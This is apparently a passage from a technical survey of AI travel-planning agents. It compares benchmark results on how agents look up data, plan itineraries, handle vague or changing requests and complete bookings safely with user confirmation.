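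| Model | All questions, supplied | All questions, gathered | Trips, supplied | Trips, gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3% | 64.0% | 49.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 62.3% | 53.7% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 48.7% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.3% | 43.3% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.7% | 27.3% | 28.4% | 19.4% |

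Every model did worse overall when it had to fetch the data. GPT-4o-mini fell to about the level of guessing on questions with an average of four options. Agents left out required arguments, used incompatible values or repeated requests endlessly when a search found nothing.

Yet four of the six models did better on trip questions when they gathered the data themselves than when it was supplied as text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 48 of the 67 questions correctly with tools and 33 with supplied text. Dihan and colleagues attribute the improvement to working step by step. The agents reasoned between tool calls, while the models given text answered directly, so the extra reasoning may have helped more than the lookups did. A fairer test would allow the same amount of reasoning in both versions.

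How much accuracy a model loses by gathering information itself also depends on how developers build the agent. Dihan and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo's ReAct loop with Chameleon, a framework that divides a task among several tool modules. The model's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 49.3%, above the 37.7% it had reached when given the information as text.

Letting the agent search again when planning fails also improves plans. In *ATLAS*, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 20.6% of TravelPlanner's validation requests when it searched once and then planned. Three rounds of checking and revision raised this to 31.1%, and further rounds added little. The rate rose to 44.4% when the checker could also trigger a new search if it found no valid plan in the collected data. In one case, no lodging in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted children under ten, so the system suggested searching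 in another city. Adding EvoAgent, a more elaborate planning method, to an agent that searched only once lowered its pass rate to 12.2%.

Tool calls can run without errors and still return poor data if the agent searches for the wrong things. In *COMPASS*, leading models made errors in fewer than 1% of their calls, but they differed in what they searched for. In one example, GPT-5 avoided weekends, searched the possible dates systematically and used price filters. Claude Sonnet 4 also used filters but tried only two dates and gave no reason for choosing them. Its plan could not include the cheapest stay if that stay was on another date.

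The format of the tools' results also affects the quality of the plans. In *WorldTravel*, 32.67% of GPT-5.2's plans were feasible when the tools returned text, compared with 19.33% when the same tools returned screenshots of web pages. For example, the model had to work out from the screenshots which entry times had sold out.

Agents usually plan worse with data they gather themselves than with data they are given. The evidence for this is fairly strong because the pattern appears in several benchmarks. The loss varies widely. On the same map questions, it was about 2 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28 for GPT-4o-mini.

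### When the data is complete

Even when given all the information it needed, GPT-4-Turbo failed more than 95% of TravelPlanner's test requests. It often broke constraints that depend on the whole trip, keeping to the budget in only 25% to 37% of its plans and meeting the minimum stay in 29% to 37%.

The model met the minimum-stay rule less often when it was given the data than when it gathered the data itself. This may be because plans made with supplied data more often named a real hotel, and only a real hotel has a minimum stay to violate. Nobody has tested this explanation.

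Xie and colleagues also tested a greedy search, a conventional program that tried to keep costs down. It met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of test plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with supplied data, which suggests that part of the difficulty was arithmetic. But none of the program's plans met all the commonsense constraints, so its final pass rate was zero.

The model also mixed up facts it was given. In one of the plans made from supplied data, it used the same flight number for the outbound and return flights. About a quarter of these plans contained something that didn't match the database, even though the model didn't need to invent anything.

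*WorldTravel* reports a more recent and more direct test. It used the 30 tasks with the largest number of fixed appointments, five in each, and compared two setups. In one, the agent looked up entry times, opening periods, minimum visit lengths, travel times and arrival buffers as usual. In the other, it received all of this information in a structured list. The table shows how many of the 30 plans were feasible in each setup.

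| Model | Agent looks up the values | All values supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 4 | 1 |

The complete list hardly changed the results. For four of the five models, the share of individual constraints broken fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, but this rarely made a whole plan feasible. With only 30 tasks, a difference of one or two plans may be due to chance. The test could have missed a modest benefit from better data, but it should have detected a large one.

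Typical mistakes in the benchmark come from failing to combine facts that are easy to find. One model scheduled an exhibition tour in the morning although the tours began at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. Another allowed two hours for an in-depth visit that needed at least four. Across the ten models, the average share of feasible plans fell from 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 3.4% for tasks with ten or eleven. People given a sample of 30 tasks produced feasible plans for about 78% of them.

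Tools can also help by doing calculations instead of supplying data. Dihan and colleagues gave models a calculator for questions about straight-line distances and compass directions. The models already had the information they needed, such as coordinates, but couldn't reliably do the geometry themselves. With the calculator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers on distance rose from 24 to 40 out of 47, and GPT-4o-mini's on direction rose from 7 to 22 out of 24. Solvers help with whole plans in a similar way, but the benefit is much larger.

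Instructions and checks can matter just as much when the facts stay the same. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) describes a system that divides a TravelPlanner request into parts, plans them separately and combines the results. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the system produced passing plans for 58.9% of requests, but only 20.0% without its step for verifying and refining plans. In another test, removing the instruction to consider constraints on the whole trip significantly reduced compliance with the budget and minimum stay.

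Newer models still have this problem. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents that work with changing geographic data, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% on judging whether a journey was feasible, but they passed most checks on the route only 19% to 21% of the time. Some of these failures may come from poor lookups, because the test doesn't compare how agents perform when they gather the data themselves with how they perform when they are given it.

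There is strong evidence that complete data isn't enough for planning trips with many connected constraints, though the best controlled test is small and predates the newest models. Complete data is more useful for some other planning problems, since leading models now solve most of NATURAL PLAN's problems when given the facts. A developer can find out which case applies by rerunning failed requests with complete and correct tool results. Requests that then succeed probably failed because of the lookups, while those that still fail need a solver, a checker or a better planning model.

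## How well current agents plan and what their lookups cost

Most of the controlled tests of data and planning used small samples or models from 2024 and 2025. Two larger benchmarks from 2026, DeepPlanning and TREK, score newer agents on complete itineraries and record how much work the agents did. Their results seem to conflict on whether more lookups lead to better plans.

### DeepPlanning

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote 120 travel requests for trips of two to seven days in China, each in both Chinese and English. Each request has its own database, averaging 7,708 records, which the agent searches with nine tools. The agent then writes an itemised budget and a timetable precise to the minute. In a sample plan for three people travelling from Hefei to Nanjing, the train arrives at 7:14, the group has 30 minutes to leave the station, and a 12-minute ride to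 the hotel costs 31 yuan.

The researchers started with cities and dates, added personal requirements such as a flight after 7:00, and then put obstacles in the database that an agent can find only by searching it, such as a museum closed on the planned day. They adjusted the records until each request had exactly one best solution.

To score a plan, a language model converts it to a fixed format and code runs 21 checks in eight areas, such as opening hours, route and cost calculation. Let $d_j$ be 1 if the plan passes every check in area $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be 1 if it meets all the user's personal requirements. The composite score is

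$$\text{Composite} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} d_j + u\right)$$

Case accuracy, DeepPlanning's name for the final pass rate, counts a plan only if $u$ and all eight $d_j$ equal 1. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) reports an itinerary that scored 93.8% on the composite but still failed because it visited the same attraction twice.

The table gives travel results from the March 2026 leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain. Each figure is an average over four runs.

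| Model | Eight areas | Personal requirements | Composite | Case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, no reasoning | 83.6% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, with reasoning | 76.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 67.5% | 58.8% | 63.1% | 6.7% |
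| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.4% | 25.1% | 41.8% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest case accuracy on DeepPlanning's travel tasks, 35.0%, when the benchmark came out in January. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 61.5% by March. The two scores are comparable because the March update corrected answers only in the shopping tasks.

Opus 4.6 produced far more fully correct plans than GPT-5.2, despite scoring slightly lower on both parts of the composite, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. GPT-5.2 failed an average of $8 \times (1-0.885) = 0.92$ areas per plan, and 65% of its plans were imperfect, so each imperfect plan failed about 1.4 areas on average. Opus 4.6 failed an average of 1.11 areas per plan, but only 38.5% of its plans were imperfect, so each of those failed about 2.9. Opus 4.6 is the better planner for a traveller, but the composite score does not reflect this.

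The 61.5% probably understates what the best agents can do now. The leaderboard has no scores for later models such as GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and Xiao and colleagues were still using Opus 4.6 as their reference in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.87% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.71% on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning agents for phones, but its tasks are too different from itinerary planning to convert those results into itinerary scores.

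### What goes wrong in the plans

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, 80 on travel and 60 on shopping. A single run could contain several errors.

The agent most often failed to fit the parts of a plan together, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping. Examples include overlapping activities, days that don't connect and trips that repeat the same type of restaurant. The agent also broke implicit constraints 86 times in travel and 21 times in shopping, for instance by trying to book a flight for four people when only two seats were left. These two categories alone average more than two errors per failed travel run, so correcting one error would often not be enough to fix the plan.

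Other errors happened earlier in the process. The agent skipped lookups, chose the wrong tool or gave it badly formed arguments. It ignored stated preferences, such as a request for a three-star hotel. Sometimes it retrieved the right fact and then changed it, for example by listing a price of 100 yuan as 150 in the itinerary.

Small models often fail before they deliver a plan. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on DeepPlanning's travel tasks. In 64% of runs, the main fault was that the model made the same call at least three times, used nearly all its steps or had to be stopped. The researchers then had a larger model rewrite the small model's instructions, tools and controls, leaving the model itself unchanged. The share of runs with these faults fell to 37%, and the share that delivered a plan rose from 59%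 to 88%.

On 72 tasks the researchers had kept out of this process, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.30. But on the tasks they had used, the share of runs that ended in a poor plan without a detected loop or other process fault rose from 10% to 28%. Better controls can therefore stop an agent from wasting calls without fixing its planning. The categories are approximate because each run counts only under the first fault the program detects, so a run counted as a loop may also have planned badly.

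### Calls, rounds and tokens

In DeepPlanning, models that made more tool calls generally scored higher on travel. GPT-5.2, the best in the original test, made about 224 calls per task, out of a maximum of 400.

With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 72.9 calls over 12.5 rounds, down from 79.5 calls over 16.9 rounds, and its case accuracy more than tripled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model replaced some trial and error with thinking. It also made more calls per round, about 5.8 instead of 4.7.

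Rounds can affect the cost more than calls do, and GPT-5.2's higher score than GPT-5.1 came with nearly ten times as many of them. With the token figures from the Chicago example, an agent that makes 224 calls one at a time reads

$$225 \times 2{,}000 + \frac{224 \times 225}{2} \times 800 \approx 20.6 \text{ million tokens}$$

If it makes the same calls in 28 bundles of eight, it reads about 2.7 million. These figures are calculated, not measured on either model. Discounts on repeated text lower the bill, but the extra rounds still add waiting time.

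### TREK

*TREK* tests agents under a much tighter limit of 15 calls, including the one that submits the plan. Calls to a travel-time calculator and a notebook don't count towards the limit. Of the 800 requests, 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. The data is synthetic and covers flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities.

Every solvable request comes with a reference plan that passes all the checks, so a perfect score is possible. About half the budgets are 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, and the rest are 35% to 80% above it.

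All nine checks are exact rules. The table shows how often two agents failed each one, counting only the requests that check applies to.

| Check | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan includes everything requested and has no gaps | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Every item exists in the database | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Bookings meet the traveller's unstated needs | 53.7% | 77.3% |
| The destination is right (one city) | 0.4% | 2.0% |
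| No destination is missing (several cities) | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| The total is within budget | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| The agent recognises whether the trip is possible | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Visits fit the opening hours | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| There is enough time between events | 13.3% | 85.4% |

GPT-5.6 got 46.2% of the solvable requests fully right and DeepSeek V3.2 got only 4.9%, largely because DeepSeek's daily schedules didn't leave enough time for travel. DeepSeek still came close to GPT-5.6 on seven of the nine checks and beat it on multi-city trips.

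That check is stricter than it may seem. For two places $d$ kilometres apart, the minimum time in minutes is

$$t_{\min} = \min\left(\max(45,\ 15 + d),\ 180 + \frac{60d}{700}\right)$$

The sandbox requires a 45-minute gap even between two museums on the same street, so a plan that leaves 20 minutes for a short walk fails. The free calculator returns the same 45-minute figure. Part of the test is therefore whether the agent follows the sandbox's rule instead of its own estimate of distance, and a developer could probably fix many such failures by enforcing the gap in code.

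### Needs that the user doesn't state

GPT-5.6 failed mainly because its bookings didn't suit the type of traveller. TREK has 13 types, such as people with pets, business travellers and couples, and 680 of the 800 requests mention at least one. Each type has a list of suitable facilities. For example, a hotel for a couple must offer a bathtub or jacuzzi, a scenic villa, or spa access.

The agents are instructed to work out what each type of traveller needs, and the search tools can filter by facility. But the agents never see the lists of features used to check their plans. A plan that puts a couple in a quiet hotel would fail if the hotel had none of the listed features, even if the couple would be happy there.

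*TREK* acknowledges devising its own facility lists. The surveys it cites show that pet owners or disabled travellers have particular concerns, but not that they require these exact facilities. The 53.7% failure rate therefore measures how often agents fail to satisfy a fixed list. It is a fair way to compare agents, since they all face the same list, but a weaker guide to how many travellers would be dissatisfied.

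*Trip+* (2026) tests agents in conversations with 11 types of traveller and reports that the agents often lose track of what the user wanted or produce plans that don't fit the user's profile.

### Recognising an impossible trip

TREK's impossible requests come in three groups of 89. Some name a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, some require a direct flight that nobody operates, and some have a budget below the lowest possible cost. In one example, a user wants to fly from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, but the database has no such flight. The agent passes only if it refuses and gives the right reason.

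GPT-5.6 did this in 97.0% of cases and Nova 2 Lite in 28.8%. The instructions list the three possible reasons and tell the agent to look up a place by name before claiming that it doesn't exist, so the task is easier than spotting an unexpected obstacle in a real request. The result is still useful because an agent that invents a flight to avoid refusing would fail.

A good planner also has to avoid refusing possible trips. GPT-5.6 misjudged 4.4% of all 800 requests, or about 35. Eight of those were impossible, which implies that it gave no usable answer to about 27 solvable requests, or 5% of all solvable requests.

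### Whether more lookups help

TREK's token counts seem to contradict DeepPlanning. The table shows seven of its 15 agents.

| Model | Solvable requests fully right | Impossible requests correctly refused | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% | 46,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% | 92,000 |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 91.0% | 78,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 86.9% | 32,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.9% | 91.0% | 270,000 |
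| Nova 2 Lite | 2.6% | 28.8% | 324,000 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 23.2% | 229,000 |

The best agent was among those that used the fewest tokens, while Nova 2 Lite used seven times as many and succeeded far less often. In DeepPlanning, by contrast, the agents that made the most lookups tended to do best.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the two benchmarks measure and allow. DeepPlanning counts calls and permits up to 400, while TREK caps the main calls at 15 and so can't show what a long search would achieve. TREK estimates that a round trip through three cities, with a hotel, an attraction and a car in each, takes 14 calls, although one search can cover several cities. Its token counts also include lookups exempt from the cap and repeated reading of earlier results, so an agent can use many tokens without learning anything new.

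The tools also differ in how much each call returns. DeepPlanning's agents may need three calls for one ride, while a single TREK search returns prices, locations and facilities together, so the same plan might take 100 calls with one set of tools and 15 with another.

The larger problem is that both comparisons are between different models. Suppose a strong model gets half its plans right and a weak one gets a tenth right, whether they make 50 calls or 200. If the strong model makes 200 calls and the weak one makes 50, success will appear to rise with the number of calls, even though the extra calls made no difference. If the strong model makes 50 and the weak one makes 200, success will appear to fall.

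In TREK, Qwen3-Next-80B consulted the free travel-time calculator on 95.6% of tasks, more than any other agent, yet it failed the travel-time check in 93.8% of cases, also the highest rate. Grok 4.3 used the calculator on only 1.5% of tasks and failed the check in 76.2% of cases. These results show that a weak planner can look up the right travel time and still write a timetable that ignores it, not that the calculator made plans worse.

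### Closer to a fair test

Xiao and colleagues come closer to an answer by keeping the model fixed. Their system, HyperMCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries a choice, completes the plan, scores it and then spends more effort on choices that led to good scores. HyperMCTS also records how groups of choices performed together, so if a certain flight and hotel appeared in a poor plan, that result can influence the search even when the agent picks them in a different order.

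The table shows case accuracy on DeepPlanning's travel tasks.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one plan | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| Reflexion, which revises after feedback | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| LATS, an earlier tree search | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| FLARE, a tree search that replans after each choice | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| HyperMCTS | 33.8% | 30.4% |

More effort clearly helped both models, but how they used it also mattered. With the same number of attempts and no record of earlier combinations, Qwen3.6-27B reached only about 22%. On the shopping tasks, HyperMCTS needed about 122 model calls and 85,000 output tokens per task. Doubling the alternatives at each step from three to six raised accuracy by at most one percentage point for any of the four tree-search methods and required much more computation.

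Even these results don't isolate the effect of lookups. The search adds reasoning, extra drafts and an automatic scorer that picks the best draft, and any of these could account for the improvement. The method also must be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy while the itinerary is still a draft but impossible once the agent has bought a ticket.

*The Default Trap* (2026) measures effort by counting how many tasks a model has completed at several points in the same runs. On airline tasks, a Gemini model without a prepared plan had completed 7.7% after 10 responses and 30.8% after 20, with no further gain by the limit of 60. The later responses may have been useless, or the remaining tasks may have been too hard for any number of responses. An agent told it has only 20 responses might also behave differently from one whose success is measured at 20 during a longer run.

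A fair test of lookups would keep the model, requests and tools the same and vary only the number of calls the agent may make, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80. Researchers would tell the agent its limit in advance and give it the same allowance for reasoning each time. They would report fully correct plans, tokens, rounds and time, and count repeated calls separately from those that return new facts. Running the same requests with all the facts supplied would show how much more lookups could improve the plans. Repeating the test with several models would show whether strong planners benefit more from extra calls than weak ones.

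Such a test would need many runs. With 120 requests and a pass rate near 50%, one run has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a real five-point gain could easily go undetected. Tian and colleagues found that one setup's average score could shift by up to 0.05 from night to night, even on the same tasks. They therefore averaged four runs and treated differences below 0.035 as noise.

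Developers can test the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. In DeepPlanning, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's case accuracy on travel from 0.4% to 35.0% but slightly lowered Qwen 3.5 Plus's. TREK's only comparison is between Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 6.6%, and Kimi K2.5, which scored 17.1%. Because these are different versions, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

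### Screenshots and changing requests

In both DeepPlanning and TREK, the tools return text and the user makes a single request. Two other benchmarks relax these conditions.

*WorldTravel*, which covers five European cities, can return its data as screenshots of booking pages instead of text. With screenshots, the share of feasible plans fell much more for some models than for others. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.67% to 2.67%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 21.33% to 14.00%. The best model on text may therefore not be the best for a developer whose tools return web pages.

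WorldTravel also separates timing from other choices. With text, GPT-5.2 broke 21.92% of the timing constraints, while people broke 6.48%. But among plans with workable timing, GPT-5.2 got 85.34% of the costs and hotel choices right, about the same as people (84.76%). GPT-5.2 had far fewer feasible plans than people did, so its plans may have come from easier requests. Still, the results suggest that scheduling is a bigger weakness than prices.

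In *TRIP-Bench* (2026), the user changes the requirements over many turns, so the agent must update the plan without losing earlier requests. Wizwand's *Interactive Agent Task on TRIP-Bench Overall*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.2 first, with 45 on a loose measure of success and 18.5 on a strict one. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's strict score from 2.3 to 10.5 but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 3 without it and 2.8 with it.

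### Models missing from the results

None of the four benchmarks covers the whole field, so their best scores come from different sets of competitors.

| Benchmark | Latest results | Best agent | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 61.5% | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 |
| TREK | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, 46.2% | All Claude and Gemini models |
| WorldTravel | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 32.67% | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 and later models |
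| TRIP-Bench | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 18.5 (strict) | GPT-5.6 and later models |

TREK didn't test Claude because the model's provider blocked access from the researchers' location. GPT-5.6 was the only leading closed model tested, which helps explain its lead of 29 percentage points over the runner-up. None of the four harder benchmarks includes the small trained planners that did well on TravelPlanner, so it is unknown whether their cost per plan would stay low on these tasks.

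## Planning for real users with live services

Benchmarks such as DeepPlanning keep the request and the prices fixed. Real users leave out details and change their minds, and an airline can sell the last seat while a traveller is still deciding. A planner for the public therefore has to talk with users and handle purchases as well as plan itineraries.

### Ask, look up or assume

When a request lacks a detail, the planner can look it up, assume a value or ask the user. Too many questions make the planner tedious, but a wrong assumption can cost money. As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile when

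$$p \times L > q$$

where $p$ is the chance that the assumption is wrong, $L$ is the cost of the mistake and $q$ is the trouble of answering.

Suppose the Chicago traveller hasn't named an airport, and the planner is 90% sure that she wants to leave from Sarasota and not Tampa. In a draft, the planner should assume Sarasota and tell her so, because she can correct a wrong guess in a moment. Before buying a non-refundable ticket for $212, it has to confirm the airport with her, because the expected loss from guessing is $0.1 \times 212 = 21.20$ dollars, which outweighs the inconvenience of a quick question.

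| Missing detail | Where to look | What to do if it is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| When she is free on Wednesday | Calendar | Ask, if an appointment has no end time |
| Departure airport | Past bookings | Assume the nearest, then confirm before buying |
| Whether the $1,900 covers meals | Nowhere | Ask before choosing a hotel |
| Aisle or window seat | Profile | Assume her last choice and show it |
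| Whether a 7:40 departure is too early | Past trips | Show her a later flight as well, if one arrives in time |

### How travel agents handle a vague request

Some details aren't in any calendar or profile because the traveller hasn't worked them out yet. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent travellers and nine professional travel agents. They identified 11 things people do with constraints and preferences while planning, in three groups: uncovering them, applying them to a plan, and managing the remaining choices.

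The agents sent out questionnaires but didn't rely on them, since clients often ignored the forms or left them incomplete. One agent asks new clients about a memorable experience from an earlier trip. If a client describes an unusual dinner in Paris, she concludes that food matters to them. When a client mentions hiking, another agent asks whether they mean an easy paved path or a dirt trail through the mountains.

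Travel agents also challenge unrealistic requests. One described clients who want to visit the Maldives but have only four days, and the flights would take up much of that time. Sun and colleagues found that the AI tools in their study didn't question requests like this.

Travellers often recognised what they wanted only when they saw an example. A mother looking for a child-friendly restaurant hadn't listed noise as a requirement, but she rejected one after reading that it was the noisiest a reviewer had ever visited. Short lists of recommendations can prevent such discoveries. One traveller noticed that he would never have learned about his destination's famous zoo from the AI tool, although an ordinary search showed it prominently.

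The last of the 11 actions is putting off a decision. Travellers and travel agents leave some choices until the trip, while AI tools tended to fill every slot. A planner could instead book the flights and hotel, reserve anything likely to sell out, and leave an afternoon open with two or three suggestions.

The study is better evidence of how people plan than of what AI planners can do now. The travellers tried Gemini and Tripadvisor for about half an hour each in summer 2024, and none had used AI to plan a trip before. The sample is small, and the researchers chose agents with good online reviews. They didn't test whether the agents' methods lead to better trips.

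### Needs that show in behaviour

A planner with access to a user's history can sometimes infer what the user needs without asking. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 cases from the anonymised logs of a Chinese map service. In one example, a user searches for a hospital near a railway station and then asks how to get there. Driving directions would answer the question but wouldn't help someone who has just arrived by train and has no car.

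To find such needs, the researchers compared each request with what the user did before and after it. They kept only the needs that an agent could have inferred from information available at the time, such as the profile, the earlier conversation, the place and the hour. Each need $i$ has a weight $w_i$, based on the user's past preferences and on how relevant the need is now. The agent's answer earns a score $c_i$ for it, and the total for unstated needs is

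$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$c_i$ is 0 or 1 for a firm requirement, and can also be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for a preference. Suppose having no car has weight 0.8 and a preference for few changes has weight 0.4. A bus route that earns 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second scores $(0.8 + 0.2)/1.2 \approx 0.83$.

The agents have 22 map tools, including one that reads the user's profile, and can question a simulated user who knows the full need. The table shows five of the 12 models, with reasoning turned off. The last column shows the approximate number of turns each model takes as a multiple of the reference conversation length, converted from its average efficiency score.

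| Model | Stated needs | Unstated needs | Turns relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.16 |

Every model did worse on unstated needs than on stated ones. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest score for sticking to its tool results (0.96), scored only 0.54 for unstated needs. Reasoning improved the three models that Bai and colleagues tested with and without it, but a gap between stated and unstated needs remained.

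None of the models opened the profile often. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents tend to ask the user for information they could have looked up themselves. The extra questions may still have been useful, because the two models that did best on unstated needs also took the most turns. But Qwen3-30B took almost as many turns and scored only 0.36, so a long conversation doesn't guarantee a high score.

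The simulated user makes asking questions look easier than it is, because it always has an answer. By contrast, one traveller whom Sun and colleagues interviewed found her idea of a good hotel too abstract to explain to a system. GPT-5.3 was one of the models under test, but it also played the user, judged the answers and supplied tool results when no stored reply matched. What people do is also an imperfect guide to what they prefer, because a person who takes the bus may have wanted a taxi and found none.

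GPT-5.6's main weakness in TREK was also in meeting unstated needs, but MapSatisfyBench draws those needs from individual histories, which are a firmer basis than TREK's fixed lists.

### When the request changes

Users also add and withdraw requirements after seeing a draft. *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, introduces TravelBench, a benchmark built from real users' queries and preferences. It has separate tasks for requests the agent can solve alone, requests that require a conversation to discover preferences, and requests the agent's tools can't fulfil. Even advanced models performed unevenly across the three. An agent that plans well from a complete request may therefore be poor at asking for missing information or saying that it can't help.

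*Trip+*, from June 2026, follows changing requirements through 153 conversations with a total of 570 user turns. The agent sees a profile of the traveller and has 11 tools that draw on a fixed database of 40 Chinese cities. At each turn, it must write a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists. The scoring code uses a hidden record of the requirements that still apply to check whether the agent included the new ones and kept the old ones.

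The table gives scores out of 1 for four of the 18 models. The last two columns cover only turns where the agent was right to write a plan.

| Model | Right type of response | New requests met | Earlier requests kept | Feasibility | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
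| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest model overall, was better at detecting changes than at revising the plan to handle them. When bad weather, a closure or traffic disrupted the trip, it chose the right type of response 90% of the time, but its revised plans scored only 0.60 for meeting the new conditions and 0.77 for keeping earlier requests. A repair program that changes the plan as little as possible, such as the one Yuan and colleagues tested, could help preserve those earlier requests.

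The model had even more trouble with ambiguous messages. In the longest conversations, which combined several updates, an unclear message on the third turn reduced its score for meeting new requests to 0.41.

### Feasible but exhausting

A plan can meet every stated requirement and still leave the traveller worn out. To measure this, *Trip+* has four language models go through each itinerary, activity by activity, from the traveller's point of view. They rate factors such as tiredness, time pressure, exposure to weather and stress over money, and the benchmark uses the median rating.

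Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace. The judges found pacing problems, such as a crowded day, too little rest or a tight connection, in 99% of its plans, and fatigue in 97%.

These percentages don't measure how bad the trips would be. A single tight connection in a week counts as a pacing problem, and the language models judging the trips can't feel tired. All 18 models also have experience scores between 0.48 and 0.52, although their feasibility scores range from 0.43 to 0.88. This may be because every model overfills the day or because the judges give middling marks to almost any itinerary. Human experts reviewed the judges' reasons in 50 cases, but nobody took the trips.

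The pace scores come from fixed rules and are easier to act on. A developer can limit daily activity hours and walking distance, require a rest after a long journey, and adjust those limits to the traveller's profile. One traveller interviewed by Sun and colleagues already plans this way, with demanding activities in the morning and quiet ones in the evening. Another complained that an AI tool had scheduled four museums in three days because he had mentioned a general interest in museums.

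### From a live price to a booking

Once the user likes a plan, the planner has little time to act on it, because flight offers soon expire. A safe purchase follows these steps:

1. The planner fetches every offer again and compares its price, times and conditions with the plan. It then repeats the budget and timing checks.
2. If a supplier offers a free hold and the user agrees, the planner places one. A hold keeps a seat or room until a deadline but may not fix the price, so the planner records exactly what the supplier has guaranteed.
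3. The application shows the user the passenger names, dates, flights or rooms, total price with taxes, cancellation terms and expiry time.
4. **The user confirms this exact purchase.** Until then, the planner must not spend money or accept terms that carry a charge.
5. The application checks the offer once more. If the price has risen or a condition has changed, it returns to step 3.
6. The application sends the booking request with a unique identifier for this purchase.
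7. If no reply arrives, the application looks for an existing booking before it tries again.
8. The planner saves the booking reference, updates the calendar and moves on to the next item.

Code should enforce the confirmation, because a model can misread "that looks good" as permission to pay. For flight A, the final request might look like this:

```json
{"tool": "book_flight",
 "arguments": {"offer_id": "A-7731", "max_total_usd": 212},
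 "added_by_application": {"confirmation_id": "c-0412",
                          "idempotency_key": "purchase-0412-1"}}
```

The application creates the confirmation number when the user presses a button, so the model can't make one up. The price limit stops the purchase if the fare rises at the last moment. The user could also approve a range in advance, such as anything up to $225, so that an increase of a few dollars doesn't require a second approval.

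The idempotency key prevents duplicate bookings. Suppose the airline issues the ticket but its reply gets lost. An agent that treats a missing reply as a failure would call again and buy a second ticket for $212. The retry has to reuse the original key so that the service, if it supports these keys, returns the first booking instead of making another. If the service doesn't support them, the application should search the user's bookings and, if the result is unclear, ask a person to check before paying again.

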